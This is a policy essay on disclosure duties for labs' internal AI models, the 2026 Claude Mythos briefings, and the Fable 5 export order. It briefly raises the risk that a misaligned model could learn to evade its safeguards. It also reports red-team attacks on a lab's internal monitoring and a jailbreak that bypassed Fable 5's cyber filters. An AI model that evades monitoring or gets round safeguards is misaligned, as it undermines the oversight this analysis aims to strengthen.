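Kwon and Casper trace the weak coverage of internal models to three gaps in the laws. One is uncertainty about which models the laws cover. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market, and internal models are never placed there. But the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and an explanatory recital treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore think that most internal models in operational use are covered. The Act exempts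 systems made solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up a company's own product development should not qualify. Their reading is reasonable, but a lab could contest it for some time.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require a lab to hand over information about a covered model on request, whether or not it released the model. But the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would take effect only when the model leaves the lab's custody, so it would not affect a lab that never planned to release the model.

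The second gap is that the rules require assessments at fixed moments, while a model inside a lab can change every day. Staff may train it further on the company's own code, connect it to other models or make several specialised copies. Suppose the imagined lab assesses its model in April and then, in 20 small steps, lets it write code, run experiments and start training runs. By June the model can do far more than it could in April, but each step may have looked too small to justify a new assessment. The European Code partly addresses this by requiring an update when, for example, a model gets new tools or more computing power to work with, but the lab still decides whether a change is big enough to require one.

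Finally, regulators depend on the lab for information, even to establish that the law applies. Officials can use New York's register to find which labs to question, but it doesn't show them what to ask about. In Europe, labs must provide detailed reports on a model's abilities when they put it on the market. Before that, officials mostly get the lab's general description of its safety procedures. The Commission could therefore learn on 15 February that a model exists and still know little about it in September.

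Legislators could fix much of the scope problem by defining a few terms, such as "extensive" internal use. The lack of independent information is more serious, because even with a perfectly drafted reporting duty, the government would rely on the lab to describe its own model accurately.

### What a fuller report would contain

The state laws largely let the lab decide what a quarterly summary contains. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure, each of which carries a risk for the lab or the public.

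| Category | What the lab would disclose | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on AI research tasks, and their share of internal computing | Rivals learn about a new training run and speed up their own work |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts check | Rivals copy the methods, and weak oversight attracts criticism |
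| Safety measures | How the lab monitors the models, and how hard it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the lab bans, and how it handles worrying behaviour | Labs examine themselves less closely, or use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own |

They would reduce these risks by publishing a short summary and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a lab can manage only a few disclosures, they would have it start with the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. For an official who doesn't know that an unreleased model exists, the most useful disclosure is how internal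 models differ from public ones. It would reveal a sudden jump in hacking ability, for instance, without giving a rival the technical details needed to copy it.

Charnock and colleagues want labs to report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. In the example, a sensible definition of "significantly" would bring the first report forward from 30 June to about 10 April. Charnock and colleagues leave that definition to future work. It is the hardest part, because a lab that has to report every change might rush its reports or avoid recording changes.

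They also think that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report can later be used against them. This seems too optimistic about confidential reports. A lab risks little by making a false statement if nobody can compare it with the model and the largest fine is $1 million. Outside access is a better safeguard. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk, although no state law requires them to.

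### When the reader sees only part of the evidence

A summary can mislead an official even if everything in it is true. Suppose a lab tells the states that the risk of catastrophe from its internal models is low. The risk could be low because the lab's safeguards work well, or only because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An official who reads just the conclusion might expect it to hold for the next model too. But if the conclusion rested on the models' limited capabilities, a more capable model would remove the main reason to think the risk is low.

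The lab might also leave out cases where its monitoring missed bad behaviour. An outside reviewer who saw those cases could still agree that the current risk was low, but would be less confident that the lab would notice if the risk rose.

The state laws do not require labs to submit the evidence behind their summaries, so an official with only a summary may be unable to tell whether a model is well guarded or merely too weak to do much harm.

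From 2028, Illinois will require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the lab and can see unredacted versions of what the lab publishes, along with other material needed for the audit. This is an improvement, but the auditor only checks whether the lab has followed the law and its own framework, and need not test the model. The law also lets the lab redact the auditor's report before the state receives it, so the officials who are supposed to act on the findings may know less than the auditor.

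### Protection for employees who report

An employee can tell the government about a model without waiting for a quarterly deadline. In the example, a safety researcher who saw a serious danger on 10 April could write to California's attorney general that day. SB 53 bars a lab from punishing "covered" employees for reporting, or from using contracts to silence them. This protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules.

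A researcher who sues over a dismissal only has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the lab pay the employee's legal fees. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates to the person who reported one.

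SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains the model, or a contractor who tests it, may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but using a dangerous model internally may not be a violation. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. It protects the disclosure of "information" but doesn't separately address employees who copy internal documents.

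Illinois has similar rules and adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients, but its act lacks California's special burden of proof. New York's amended AI law still has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects some reports of danger to public health or safety.

The need for such rules became clear in 2024. That May, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from these promises. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to waive their right to SEC rewards for tips.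 An SEC rule bars companies, including private ones, from impeding people from reporting possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. It has since published a "Raising Concerns Policy" that explains how staff can report problems.

The SEC investigates in private, so outsiders could not tell from the complaint whether officials were acting on it. Senator Chuck Grassley took notice of the complaint and asked OpenAI for its agreements. In May 2025, he and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Senate sent to its labour committee. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials or Congress about a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or about a lab's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.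 Its definition of who is protected is much wider than California's. It would also stop labs from using employment contracts to remove these rights, which was the main issue in the OpenAI complaint.

### What labs have filed so far

The public cannot count the reports labs have filed under SB 53, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised totals and will omit anything that could harm trade secrets or national security. SB 53 requires no annual report on the internal-use summaries, the filings most likely to reveal an unreleased model. New York's first annual report is due in 2028, and Illinois's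 by 2029.

Careless drafting may have left gaps in this secrecy. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421 of the law, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20. Judges would probably treat both as mistakes and keep the documents private, though a journalist might still find them worth requesting.

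Enforcement should be easier to see, because only the attorney general can seek the main penalties and has to go to court to do so. New York and Illinois can't enforce their duties until those duties take effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group outside government that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattack. The group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that these were missing.

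OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no firm evidence that this one did. Since SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own framework, the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by the framework's wording. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had released the model and published a description of its safeguards. The group would have had access to neither if OpenAI had used the model only internally.

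## Claude Mythos, spring 2026: who was told, and in what order

In spring 2026, Anthropic was suing the US government when it warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. No federal law required the warning. Reporters covered the events closely, but it is still unclear whether any official heard about the model before the public did.

### From internal use to limited release

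Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried Mythos in February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that the model's abilities staggered him. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February.

Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon were collapsing at about the same time. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump posted that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

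The label probably dates from late February or the first days of March, since Anthropic filed two lawsuits in early March (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*). Later that month, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). An appeals court ruled against the company on 8 April, after which it could sell to the rest of the government but not to the Pentagon. In *joanv's Shortform*, joanv asked whether the Pentagon already knew about Mythos when it demanded unrestricted use, but offered no evidence that it did.

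The public learned of the model on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had misconfigured its publishing software and left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. One was a draft announcement that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and proposed giving it to defenders first. Another described a retreat in England where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said that a small group of customers was already testing it, so some businesses knew about Mythos by then, whether or not any officials did.

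Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "privately warning top government officials" that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies about AI security on a call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) places the call a week before the release, so around 31 March. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call in April with partly different participants. It adds that a White House briefing had helped alarm Vance, who worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts the call in the week of 21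 April. There may have been two calls, so the White House briefing is hard to date.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, gathered Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems.

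### Before or after the leak?

Anthropic has said that it briefed senior officials before 7 April. Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* attributes this account to a company official, who said the talks included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, gives the same account. Both articles rely on the company, so they count as one source. When a reporter asked exactly which officials it had briefed, Anthropic declined to say, according to Field (2026), *Anthropic's new cybersecurity model could get it back in the government's good graces*.

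The Axios report means the first briefing happened by 29 March, at most 33 days after staff began using the model. Only one report suggests an earlier briefing, before the leak, and its evidence is weak. On 10 April, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Anthropic had warned officials "at least a month ago", which would mean by about 10 March. But Nolan credited Axios, whose report of the private warnings was only 12 days old and gave no start date. Nolan also quoted the Project Glasswing announcement as calling these briefings a "priority from the start", but the current version lacks that phrase and mentions only "ongoing discussions" with officials.

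The government organisations that tested Mythos before its release may well have started before the leak, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published on 7 April, gives no dates for their work. Anthropic may also have had to send California a confidential summary under SB 53 around the end of March.

The public record therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic first briefed officials before or after the leak. Before seems somewhat more likely, because Anthropic had already shared the model with customers and was planning a release built around cyber defence. But three days is also enough time to brief senior officials after a leak. The order matters for judging Anthropic's candour, because after 26 March it would mostly have been explaining a secret that *Fortune* had already published rather than disclosing one. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing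 the date of its first briefing.

### A briefing is not access

An agency that gets only a briefing cannot use the model to search its own networks for flaws before an attacker does.

CISA was briefed on Mythos but had no access to it for about two months. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the agency did not have the model. This corrected an Axios report from a few days earlier that CISA was testing it, and later coverage supports the correction. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* dates the agency's access to around the second week of June.

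The NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. A few outsiders also gained access before CISA did. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) cites reports from 21 and 22 April that three people had reached the model without permission through a vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had since ended their access.

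| Audience | Heard about Mythos | Had the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access customers | By 26 March | By 26 March |
| CISA | Before 7 April | Around the second week of June |
| CAISI | Before 7 April | Reportedly by 21 April |
| US Treasury | By 7 April | Still negotiating on 21 April |
| UK AISI | Date unknown | By 17 April |
| NSA | Date unknown | By 19 April |
| European Commission | In talks by 17 April | No access reported |
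| House Homeland Security Committee | Briefing in mid-May | No access reported |

Blaming Anthropic alone for CISA's wait would be unfair. The company chose the first recipients, but it told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos. On 14 April, the White House budget office told agencies by email that it was setting up protections before they could use the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump wanted to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed the agency down.

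Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, at the White House on 17 April. They mainly discussed access. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting and focus on how other departments would use Mythos. Both sides called the meeting productive.

The bank chiefs whom Bessent and Powell summoned heard about the danger weeks before most agencies' technology chiefs or the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May, a month after the release, and its executives briefed the committee in mid-May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. In June the technology chiefs were still complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use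 the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

Once officials knew about Mythos, they also gained a say in who else could have it. In April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* summarises reporting that administration officials opposed this on security grounds, and that one source feared the newcomers would use up computing power the government needed. Anthropic denied any shortage and said it was discussing new participants with the government. It did not announce an expansion until 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, including the US government. The administration had delayed part of the release without using any publicly known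 formal power.

US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The results were more alarming than a briefing, and they did not stay secret for long. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, told a Senate banking hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later reported a milder account from an anonymous official, who said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The difference is large, and the public cannot check which account is closer to the test results.

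### Foreign and state governments

Britain had more access than any other foreign government whose access is known. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and called it a "step up" from earlier models, warning that it could exploit poorly defended systems. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute, so they had the model about seven weeks before CISA did.

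A European Commission spokesman said on 17 April that Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including some it had not yet released in Europe. By June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to partners in other countries, according to Defense One, whose article does not name them.

California's cyber centre seems to have relied on the news for its information about Mythos. The centre is part of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and its bulletin of 28 April tells readers where to submit them. But the bulletin lists only public sources and gives the release date of Mythos as 14 April, a week after the actual date. The centre may have known more, since a public bulletin would naturally leave out confidential filings, but an office in direct contact with Anthropic would probably have got the date right.

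### Why tell a government you are suing?

Anthropic says it told the government out of duty. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff" and reports that the company would also talk to officials about its next models. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called Anthropic's handling of the model public-spirited. Anthropic's choice to tell CISA gives this explanation some support, because a shrinking civilian agency could do little to lift the Pentagon's ban. But CISA is also the obvious agency to tell about software flaws, whatever the motive.

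A lab trying to protect itself would have behaved in much the same way. If criminals had stolen Mythos, or a rival's similar model had brought down a hospital network, officials would have asked why Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also could not have kept quiet for long. The illustrative lab in the self-reporting model stayed silent because it saw only a 20% chance of discovery. A lab about to share its model with 50 organisations might put that chance at 90%, which raises the expected cost of silence to $1.35 billion, nearly four times the net cost of telling.

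Some analysts suspected that the warnings about the model were marketing. Warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had recommended the model to Wall Street, an endorsement few companies get. Once Project Glasswing's members had used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. But Anthropic also gave away up to $100 million of usage and held its best model back from general sale, at least for a while.

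The warning was also well founded. UK AISI's tests supported Anthropic's main claim, and so did David Sacks, one of the company's sharpest critics, who said that this time the fear was "more on the real side". Researchers at the security firm AISLE showed that small, freely available models could spot several of the same bugs, but they had first pointed the models at the faulty code, which skipped the harder task of finding it among millions of lines. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since an accurate warning can also be good for business.

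Some officials thought that Anthropic wanted to repair its relations with the government. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", adding, "They're succeeding." Anthropic had a financial reason to seek better relations, since it had told the court that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. It also hired consultants with ties to Trump, but according to The Next Web it did so after the court defeat of 8 April, and the briefings had begun by then.

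These motives are hard to separate because each gave Anthropic a reason to tell the government. The wish for better relations probably explains the negotiations of mid-April better than it explains the first warning. A lab with no sense of duty could have made the same choice, so the briefings are weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if candour were against its interests.

### Labs that would rather stay silent

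Anthropic's unusual position made disclosure easier. It had campaigned for federal AI rules more than its rivals had, and it planned to share the model with outsiders within weeks. The government had already imposed one of the harshest penalties available to it, so Anthropic had less to lose if the briefing angered officials. A lab that is on good terms with Washington and plans to use its model only internally has more to lose by disclosing it and a much better chance of keeping it secret.

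The case shows that a lab can still talk to other departments during a bitter fight with one. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. The energy and treasury departments worried about attacks on the power grid and the banks, and had little interest in the argument over autonomous weapons. A lab that wants to disclose can therefore look for a part of the government that needs what it has, though this also lets it choose the most sympathetic audience.

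Anthropic's experience afterwards may still discourage other labs from briefing governments. The briefings helped ease tensions with the White House, but officials then held back the model's wider release, and in June the administration restricted its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* raises the possibility that the government was in effect punishing Anthropic for sounding the alarm. It points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% on UK AISI's expert cyber tasks, about the same as Mythos's 69%.

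At least one rival, OpenAI, still consulted the administration before previewing its own advanced cyber model that spring, according to the Journal. But OpenAI was also about to let customers use its model, so officials would soon have heard about it anyway. Neither company had to decide whether to reveal a model it could have kept secret.

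## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

US officials knew about Claude Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic had told them several times that it planned to launch the model on 9 June 2026, and they raised no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days after the launch, officials learned that Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. The next day, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down worldwide.

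### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. None found a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. But Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

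Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a bypass and promptly told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

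Amazon tests and hosts Anthropic's models, so its position was much like that of a cartel member who could confess first. Unlike the cartel member, it could not gain immunity by coming forward, and it risked a good deal because it had invested in Anthropic. Jassy may not have expected his remark to have such large consequences.

On Friday the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company's side. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

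### How export law came to cover the use of a model

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through detailed regulations. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, so outsiders can see which provisions it cites, but they have to infer some of the reasoning. It probably went like this:

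1. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and Commerce treated the two models as such technology.
2. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce decided that the models posed this risk.
3. Commerce told Anthropic about the requirement in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that takes effect at once.
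4. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore also covered foreigners in America, except for permanent residents.

An is-informed letter needs no public reasons because it isn't a general rule. A new regulation for the whole industry would normally go through public notice and comment, but a letter to one company skips that step. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters, without publishing them, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary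 licence applications.

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but threatened criminal and civil penalties. A wilful violation of the Act can bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach about $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 users could cost a lab $3 billion. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a lab has far more reason to fear an export order than a state reporting law.

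Commerce had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Earlier AI controls mostly covered chips. A Biden-era rule briefly added model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any access to it. A control on weights fits the law best because the weights are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

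The case for controlling customers' access is weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website in June. They concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann in the 1990s after copies of his encryption program had gone abroad, whereas a Fable user in Paris receives only the model's answers.

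Commerce could reply that providing a model's answers is enough to count as a deemed export, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has complained of Chinese labs doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover the finished, machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a question a deemed export.

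Commerce might instead argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology, since they could help someone use cyberattack tools. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs. It also applied to every country, while the military-intelligence rule covers only a few countries. The best defence of that breadth is practical, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere and Anthropic could not tell who its users were.

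Lawyers disagreed about how strong the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible on its face, unlike the "supply chain risk" label the Pentagon had put on Anthropic earlier in the year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the order a week later.

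Congress could only ask questions, and on 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 of them, asking for answers by 26 June. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked, among other things, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, who had tested the model, whether other public models had the same capability, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They offered to hear some of the answers in a classified session, which would have informed Congress but not the public.

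### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic and the administration have given very different accounts of what happened before the letter arrived.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | The government explicitly approved Fable 5 | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order on AI and cyber security |
| Notice | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline | Officials begged the company for hours, and controls were a last resort |
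| Evidence | Officials described a narrow bypass verbally and gave no details of the threat | A partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass |
| Seriousness | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find | It made a "cyber weapon" usable |
| Response | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Dario Amodei refused to fix the model or withdraw it |

The two accounts of the timing conflict less than they seem to. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so Anthropic could have faced a 90-minute deadline and then hours of argument. But one official said the talks began early on Friday, which doesn't fit the company's account. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

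On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

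The officials had some reason to worry. An administration official told Axios that other models did not matter in the same way because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the public's protection depended on Fable's filters, its training to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring for misuse. A small hole in its filters may be more worrying than the same hole in a weaker model's filters, because the next one might be larger. Anthropic replied that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests too, so a minor bypass lets through only requests of that kind. This seems a good reason to study the bypass for a week before deciding, though officials who feared an attack on the banks may have thought they could not wait that long.

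The government probably did little checking of its own before it acted. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any assessment of the bypass itself must have been quick, unless the work had started earlier.

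Officials already distrusted Anthropic, which probably contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan summarise reporting by *The Washington Post* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom, the company named in some reports, denied having any. White House officials told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that they had first threatened export controls over this, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said that it cut the company off without being threatened. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that nobody had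 raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass.

Amazon's report therefore triggered the order, but the officials who received it had already considered the remedy and had a grievance against Anthropic. The same report about a lab they trusted might have led only to a phone call. It is harder to say how much the Pentagon dispute also mattered. David Sacks denied any connection, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

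### From the shutdown to the lifting of controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, including Nicholas Carlini, whose own tests of the first Mythos model had alarmed him in February. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, partly because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no lab can build such safeguards. On 18 June both models were still offline and the two sides were still working on a deal, although some accounts say access returned that day.

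The government first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed, remained under the order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could choose who received it.

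On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's announcement between them list what the company had agreed to do:

- Give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Look actively for security risks and fix them.
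- Inform the government of malicious activity, including significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the fixes.
- Show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software flaws.
- Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- Work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and with other labs on a shared voluntary standard.

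Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic and the government had worked together on testing before release for nearly two years. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One proposed criterion is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on that criterion, given Anthropic's own tests.

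Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is keeping them. Anthropic also cannot be sure what would count as a breach.

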